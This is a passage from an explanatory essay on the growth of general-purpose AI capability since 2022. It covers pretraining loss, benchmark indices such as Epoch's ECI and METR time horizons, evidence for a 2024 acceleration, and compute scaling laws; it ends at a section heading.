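# Why general-purpose AI has improved so quickly since 2022, and where the improvement may stop

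## What general-purpose models are and how they are trained

General-purpose AI models are large neural networks that a company trains once and that people then use for many kinds of work, such as writing, programming, research and operating a computer. The first to reach a wide public was GPT-3.5, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, compares its fluent conversation, which was new at the time, with the achievements of OpenAI's newest models, which include results on open problems in mathematics. One problem concerns how close together prime numbers keep occurring, however large they get. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240.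 A 2026 model then helped lower it to 186, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name.

In 2022 ChatGPT could explain how to fill in an online form, but the user had to fill it in. GPT-6 Astra can operate the computer and complete the form itself. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of multi-step computer work, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI has already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

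Readers need some idea of how companies build these models to understand what caused a change this large in four years and what could end it.

### From text to a pretrained model

The models are trained on text, which a program called a tokenizer first splits into tokens. A token is a short string of characters. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Each token has a number in a fixed list, which had about 100,000 entries for GPT-3.5.

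The network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large model of recent design may have 400 billion parameters and use 13 billion of them for any one token. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the process. The model predicts each token in a sequence from the tokens before it, and a formula converts the probabilities into a measure of error. Backpropagation then calculates how to change each parameter to make the true sequence slightly more likely. The company repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct token at every position, or tell the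 network which facts or rules to learn.

Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 380 years, so companies run many thousands of chips in parallel.

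Companies mostly keep their real training compute figures secret. In a rare exception, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Claude's developer Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's training record. The disclosure surprised people because California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP in their AI safety laws as the threshold above which a model counts as a frontier model.

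### Pretraining loss and perplexity

The error measured in that loop is called pretraining loss, and much of the argument about progress depends on it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in a text.

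Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Probability of the correct token | Negative natural log | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 2.08 | 3 |
| **Mean** | **1.39** | **2** |

The loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39 ≈ 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The logarithm also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct token adds 4.6 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, and 9.2 if the probability was one in ten thousand.

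Loss is also called "log-perplexity", and journalists tend to drop the "log". The perplexity of about 0.99 that Stanciuc gives for GPT-3.5 must be a log-perplexity, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1; the actual perplexity is about 2.7. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use the right term for the same series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI measured the series on "held-out" text from its own codebase, which it kept out of the training data so that a model could not do well by having memorised it.

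Comparing losses between companies can be misleading because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, different tokenizers and different data give different scores. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, so that the losses on its tokens add up to 30 for each model. If one model's tokenizer splits the paragraph into 25 tokens, that model's mean loss is 1.2. If the other model's tokenizer splits it into 20 longer tokens, that model's mean loss is 1.5, so it looks worse even though it predicts the paragraph equally well.

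### Why predicting text can require knowledge and reasoning

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor (or equivalently, a compressor) on a very large body of data. He thinks modern AI only looks from a distance like older software, a set of techniques each aimed at a particular capability. In his view, practice at predicting the next token is the main thing that helps a model with prime numbers, though the connection is far from obvious.

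The word "equivalently" is exact. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. The sender can use fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.125 takes three. The three tokens in the table take six bits in total. The receiver runs the same model, gets the same probabilities and recovers the text without error. Greene notes that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of this minimum even on long sequences. The average number of bits per token is the pretraining loss in another unit, so training a model to a lower loss is training it to compress text into a smaller file.

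A file can be compressed only if it contains regularities, and the regularities in text include those of whatever the text is about. For example, suppose a model must complete "4,817 + 2,396 =" and each digit of the answer is one token. A model that has learned only that digits follow an equals sign must spread its probability over all ten digits, which gives a loss of 2.3 per digit and about 9.2 for the four. A model that can add has a loss close to zero. Memorising the answers would be a poor alternative because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. The same is largely true of predicting the last line of a proof or the value that a piece of code will return. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, similarly reasoned that a model that predicts unseen data well has discovered structure in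 it.

This argument shows that knowledge and reasoning would lower the loss, but not that training will produce them or that any particular fall in the loss came from them. A model can also improve by getting better at predicting punctuation and stock phrases, which are far more common in text than arithmetic. If one token in a thousand depends on a step of reasoning, raising the probability of the correct token there from 0.1 to 0.9 would lower the mean loss by only about 0.002, even though the model would go from usually failing at those steps to usually succeeding.

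A large gain in ability can therefore show up as only a tiny change in the average loss, which fits the GPT-4.5 team's view that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. It also means that nobody can tell from the loss alone which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. Past results support Pachocki's view more than the theory does. Raschka notes that the loss does not measure success at tasks, but he finds it fascinating how closely it has tracked the performance people perceive in use.

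### Post-training, the harness and the foundation model

A pretrained model only continues text. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When a computer can check the answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

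A harness is the software that connects a finished model to tools, files and other programs. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long programming job can exceed that limit. When that happens, the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. The model's parameters do not change, but the system can finish jobs that it would otherwise have lost track of.

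According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives post-training a larger role. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. The explanation for the progress since 2022 depends a good deal on whether post-training adds abilities or mostly brings out those gained in pretraining. Pretraining loss cannot settle this question because developers measure it on the raw model, before post-training, which Mowshowitz says leaves out "at least half the picture".

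A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once on broad data and that then serves many tasks. A chatbot is one product that a company can build on such a model. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, and also sells access to other firms. Cognition put it into its programming agent, Devin, on the day of release, and the legal software company Harvey tried it on complex legal work. When the foundation model improves, largely unrelated products can improve together. This is new in software, where improving a chess program, for example, did not improve a spreadsheet program.

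### General capability and task-specific fit

AI models can improve for different reasons. One is greater general capability, which means whatever makes a model better at many unrelated tasks at once. Another is better task-specific fit, a close match between the model's training, tools and setting and one particular kind of task. A cook who has worked the breakfast shift in a school canteen for ten years has better task-specific fit than a newcomer from a good restaurant, and will easily do better at breakfast there. If both cater a wedding in an unfamiliar kitchen, the newcomer will probably do better because of greater general capability.

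A single test score cannot separate general capability from fit, and even a long list of scores leaves room for doubt. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test for which OpenAI published both scores, from cybersecurity to medicine. This suggests general capability, but the size of the gains varied enormously. Results rose from 0.19 to 0.84 on a test of transcribing string-quartet scores, from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-science test. OpenAI also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", so some of the gain on office work may well come from fit.

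The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which evens out such quirks. But the index would also rise if a company fitted its model to many tasks one at a time. This is plausible, since 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of practice tasks with its own scoring. A model fitted to enough separate tasks would be hard to distinguish from a general one until someone tested it on a task unlike any of them.

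There are three competing explanations for the progress since 2022. The first is more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The second is better data and algorithms, which get more out of each operation. The third is reinforcement learning, together with the longer reasoning it has taught models to do before they answer. Some forecasters expect progress to slow as money, electricity, chips and data run short, while others expect it to accelerate as AI does more of the work of building AI. Still others expect current methods to reach a ceiling below artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The explanations could all be partly right, and the forecasts could come true one after another.

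## How fast capability has grown since 2022

### Why a single test cannot show the trend

Hardly any test stays useful for four years, so it is difficult to measure progress since 2022 by giving every model the same one. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the best score has risen from 18% to 98.5%, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. Researchers call such a test saturated, because even a far better model could add only another 1.5 points. Very hard tests, in contrast, can fail to distinguish between weaker models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

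A benchmark therefore separates models only within a limited range of ability, and the best models usually cross that range within a few years, sometimes within months. Tracking progress over a longer period requires linking many benchmarks of different difficulty. The ECI does this using a method that Ho and colleagues developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with funding from Google DeepMind.

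### How the index joins tests together

The method rests on one formula:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

On a benchmark with a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The third unit adds only seven percentage points and the fourth only three, so as the benchmark saturates, the score barely moves even though the model keeps improving by equal steps. The steepness, a, depends on how varied the questions are. If they are all about equally hard, a might be 3, and a lead of one unit then gives 95%.

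Models that have taken two benchmarks let us compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose an older model scores 73% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, both with a = 1. It must be one unit above the easy test and two units below the hard one, so the hard test is three units harder. Now suppose a newer model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. It must be level with that test, which puts it two units above the older model. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy test.

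No values of C, D and a fit real data perfectly, so a computer looks for those that come closest to all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave the computer no release dates or training compute, yet found that the capabilities of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time. They warn that the method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them.

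The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every a. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In the original paper these two models were 0.84 units apart, so one unit in the formula equals about 24 points on the index.

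The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. A company can train its models to do well on a well-known test, or publish only its best results. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It has less protection against companies training for the test, and it notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

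### The scores so far

The scores below all come from one version of the index, which Epoch AI used for an analysis of data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 | 152–155 |
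| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The best score rose 36 points in 39 months, including about four in the first 15 months and twenty in the next 14. Epoch AI describes the record with two straight lines. The line for the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, climbs 6 points a year. The line for the best reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, climbs 14 points a year. It starts almost five points above the first line in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

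This version of the index excludes models released before 2023, including GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Epoch AI had earlier extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting models with fewer test results, which put GPT-3.5 at 119 and GPT-4 at 126. But the 90% range for GPT-3.5 was 104 to 122, so the gap between the two models could be a few points or more than twenty.

GPT-6 Astra has reached 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The newest score is 174, which Globaia gives for Claude Fable 5.2, a model of November 2026. The 12-point difference from June's record of 162 is not a reliable measure of five months' progress, because Epoch changed the statistics behind the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records. The new version puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, which makes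 the climb since March 2023 52 points. Extending the September trend line to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, and the change of method may account for some of its lead over the trend.

Estimates of the yearly pace have shifted for similar reasons. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a gain of about 8 points a year before a break in April 2024 and about 15 after it. The September 2026 analysis gave 6 and 14. Epoch's newest estimate is 16.6 points a year. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score can change even if it has no new results. The two analyses also fitted the trend differently. The first forced the lines before and after the break to meet, while the September analysis allowed a gap between them and so counted part of the gain as a jump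 rather than as yearly growth.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. For the first analysis, Epoch AI gave 90% ranges of 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. All the later figures fall within these ranges. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Improvement in Anthropic's models may have sped up again since October 2025, from about 15 points a year to 29 on the company's own version of the index, according to an assessment that Globaia summarizes.

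### METR's time horizon

An index score of 150 means little to anyone who has not used GPT-5. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures capability in units of time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it fails on 50% of attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours count as a two-hour task. Each model then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a curve:

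chance of success = σ(b(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, since the chance is 50% when t equals h. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the problem. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot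 necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work.

The horizon has grown exponentially. METR originally estimated, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, that it doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 and 2025 alone, tested on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was three to four months, which is at least an eightfold increase a year. According to Globaia, a line fitted to everything since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days. A few of the measurements collected by Epoch AI show the growth speeding up. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling every eight months. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes less than ten months later, a doubling about every four months.

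METR's tasks have become too easy for the newest models. METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already acknowledged that the latest models failed at relatively few of the tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

A shortage of hard tasks makes METR's estimates much less reliable. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Suppose the longest useful tasks take eight hours and a model succeeds at 70% of them. The 50% point is then somewhere beyond eight hours, and its position depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the horizon is about 21 hours, but if each doubling lowers them by 0.3, it is about 57 hours. A few lucky or unlucky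 runs could change the estimate by that much.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Small choices in the analysis have also begun to matter. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

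By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours. In May METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no further logged update when it consulted the page on 6 October. The time horizon is therefore good evidence about the years through 2025, rather poor evidence about 2026, and almost no evidence about this autumn's models.

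### Epoch's test for an acceleration

It is easy to see a bend in a graph that isn't really there, particularly when the graph has fewer than twenty points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful public test of whether progress really sped up in 2024. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

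Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, meaning steady progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line with a single bend, placed wherever it best fit the data. The other five allowed progress to accelerate smoothly: a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

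A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the scores of later models. It then added one model at a time, repeating the test until it reached the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Epoch also repeated the test with four ways of choosing the data points, in case frequent releases made progress look faster than it was, and checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve predicted best.

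On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated. Two separate lines predicted progress best across these three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then growth two to three times as fast as before. The cause is harder to identify because companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more test-time compute within the same few months. Epoch also could not determine the exact form of the acceleration, since several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on any one measure. Longer-term forecasts depend on that form, because curves that are hard to tell apart over three years can give very different results after six.

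WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line, with no acceleration, predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark differs from the work companies have recently trained their models to do, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

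Epoch also warns that the three positive results draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately sought improvement and where checkable answers suit reinforcement learning. Progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are harder to check. Given this warning and the exception, the test supports the claim that "AI progress doubled its pace in 2024" only for checkable technical work.

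### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

A more basic objection would apply even if the data were perfect. Saying that progress has doubled its pace requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of progress, and nobody has such a scale for capability. Rock-climbing grades have a similar problem. They rank routes reliably by difficulty but may not be evenly spaced, so a climber who went up two grades last year and one this year has not necessarily improved half as fast this year.

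Epoch AI accepts that the absolute values of the ECI are meaningless, but maintains that the scale is linear, so that ten points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it and a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. The benchmark results alone cannot establish this. They show which models do better, but the spacing between models depends on the choice of the logistic function and the assumption that the same function suits every benchmark. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Stretching the lower part of the scale enough would remove the acceleration without changing the order of the models.

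The November 2026 revision of Epoch's index shows how much the estimated speed-up can depend on the score of one early model. Both the September and November versions put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the revision moved GPT-4 from four points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet to eight points below. This raised the pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 points a year to a little over 6. The pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was almost 18 points a year in both versions, so progress sped up nearly sixfold by the September version and nearly threefold by the November one. The change is within Epoch's stated margin of error for GPT-4, and Epoch's published slopes use many more models than these three, but the slow early period does rest on a handful of uncertain scores.

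The objection also applies to the time horizon, even though hours and minutes are real units, because one still has to choose between counting hours and counting doublings. The time horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 4.9 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and then to roughly 17 hours by April 2026. Those last five months added more hours than all the years before them, but fewer than two of the roughly fifteen doublings. It is hard to believe that most of the progress came in those five months, and METR's graphs suggest counting doublings, but the measurements do not establish which count is right. The time people need for a task may rise very steeply with its difficulty, in which case a modest gain in skill would let models complete much longer tasks.

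The trends in the ECI and the time horizon change slope at about the same time, which could suggest that the change is not an accident of either measure. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to the trend METR measured.

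But the two measures could share a distortion. Each joins an older set of easier tests to a newer set with more programming, mathematics and multi-step reasoning. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, and models reached them in 2024, steady improvement could look like a bend in both graphs. The steepness term in the ECI should correct for this, but only if the logistic function fits both old and new tests. The distortion would explain why WeirdML V2 shows no bend, since it is a single benchmark with no join. But WeirdML V2 would also show no bend if Epoch is right that companies had not trained their models for that kind of work. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a varied set of tests, each broad enough to cover models from both 2023 and 2026. Epoch names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

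The objection about spacing does not affect the order of the models, which shows the best models being overtaken repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. These shorter leads rule out a long standstill among the best models, but they don't prove that progress is faster, because more companies now compete and they release models more often. Results on a fixed test also remain meaningful. On four tests of AI agents, covering websites, computer use, typed system commands and cybersecurity, the best models scored between 1% and 20% as recently as 2024. They have since reached 66% to 93%, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that Globaia reproduces.

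Even the slopes have a definite meaning as measures of test performance. In the formula, a gain of a given size in C multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. With a = 1, a gain of 6 points raises the odds by about 29%, and a gain of 14 points raises them by about 80%. So if the logistic function fits reasonably well, the odds of passing a given test of this kind did begin to grow faster after 2024. The objection only rules out inferring from this that intelligence or usefulness began to grow twice as fast.

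Direct evidence also makes that step look doubtful. Software maintainers would reject about half of the programming solutions that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, according to a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

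## The case that computing power drives progress

The simplest explanation for the rise in test scores since 2022 is that companies have put far more computation into their models. People who hold this view think methods have some value, but that an ordinary method with ten times the compute will usually beat a clever one without it. They also think that researchers, whose job is to invent methods, tend to overrate them.

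### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back, and a simpler method that could use more computation overtook it. Sutton explains that computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over slightly more than the length of a typical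 research project.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote down a similar view in 2017 and called it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he still holds it. He thinks cleverness "doesn't matter very much" and only about seven things do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that the model can keep pursuing at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable.

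That list weakens the case considerably, since many people would call choosing better data or a better training goal a better method. Sutton makes a similar concession in his essay when he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with compute, because a researcher still has to pick one of them. Computers beat the best Go players about 20 years after they beat the best chess players, and search in Go also needed a way of judging positions, which the program learned by playing against itself. A more defensible version of the view is that, among methods able to use more compute, the amount of compute matters more than the differences between the methods. The scaling laws quantify this version.

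### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. Pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. Ten times more compute, used efficiently, lowered the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

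The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training them all on about the same amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. This rate should shrink towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length.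 Short runs therefore stopped while the adjustments were still large, and looked worse than they should have.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with roughly the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Such a gain with similar compute is evidence against the view that only compute matters.

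Developers have since moved away from the Chinchilla rule too. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They accept a somewhat higher loss than a larger model trained with the same compute would have, because the small model will be cheaper to use for years.

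### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model can't predict every next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss.

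Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Suppose a developer has ten times more compute. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, N and D can grow by any two factors that multiply to ten. The formula favors 2.83 times more parameters and 3.53 times more tokens:

- The parameter penalty falls to 2.83^(−0.34) = 0.70 of its old value.
- The data penalty falls to 3.53^(−0.28) = 0.70 of its old value.

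Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 30%. The sequence below uses E = 1.69 and starts close to the loss the formula gives for 10²³ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.300 | 1.990 | |
| 10²⁴ | 0.211 | 1.901 | 0.089 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.148 | 1.838 | 0.063 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.104 | 1.794 | 0.044 |

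Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes a hundred times as much additional compute as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, and produces half the improvement. A company that wants to cut the reducible loss by the same percentage every year must therefore multiply its compute every year. Adding the same number of chips each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

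The exact numbers have changed since 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula fit it badly. The curve-fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the gain from ten times more compute rises to 34%. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the models' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the main results still held.

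The corrected formula also shows how much Chinchilla's better split of the compute budget helped. At Gopher's compute, switching to the best split lowers the loss about as much as doubling the compute of a model that already uses the best split. This gain from method is useful, but at recent rates of growth companies double their training compute in about five months.

### How fast training compute has grown

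Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. It had earlier found growth of four- to fivefold a year among notable models from 2010 to May 2024. Companies have achieved this growth by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the total scaling since 2018.

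Most of the growth in training compute has come from spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by only 49% a year since 2023. Sutton's essay relied on computation getting cheaper, but at that rate, falling prices alone would have increased compute about tenfold in six years. Whether larger budgets caused the progress does not depend on how long companies can keep multiplying them.

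Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible loss falls by about 22% a year if compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it well between model size and training data.

For test scores, Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three families of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. The four models in each family share the same data and methods but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates its effect. Capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average, a fivefold increase in compute raised capability by 0.27 units in their formula, or about 6 points on the ECI. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so growth in compute would account for about half of their progress. The slope differed between families, so the share could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

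### The "secret sauce" study

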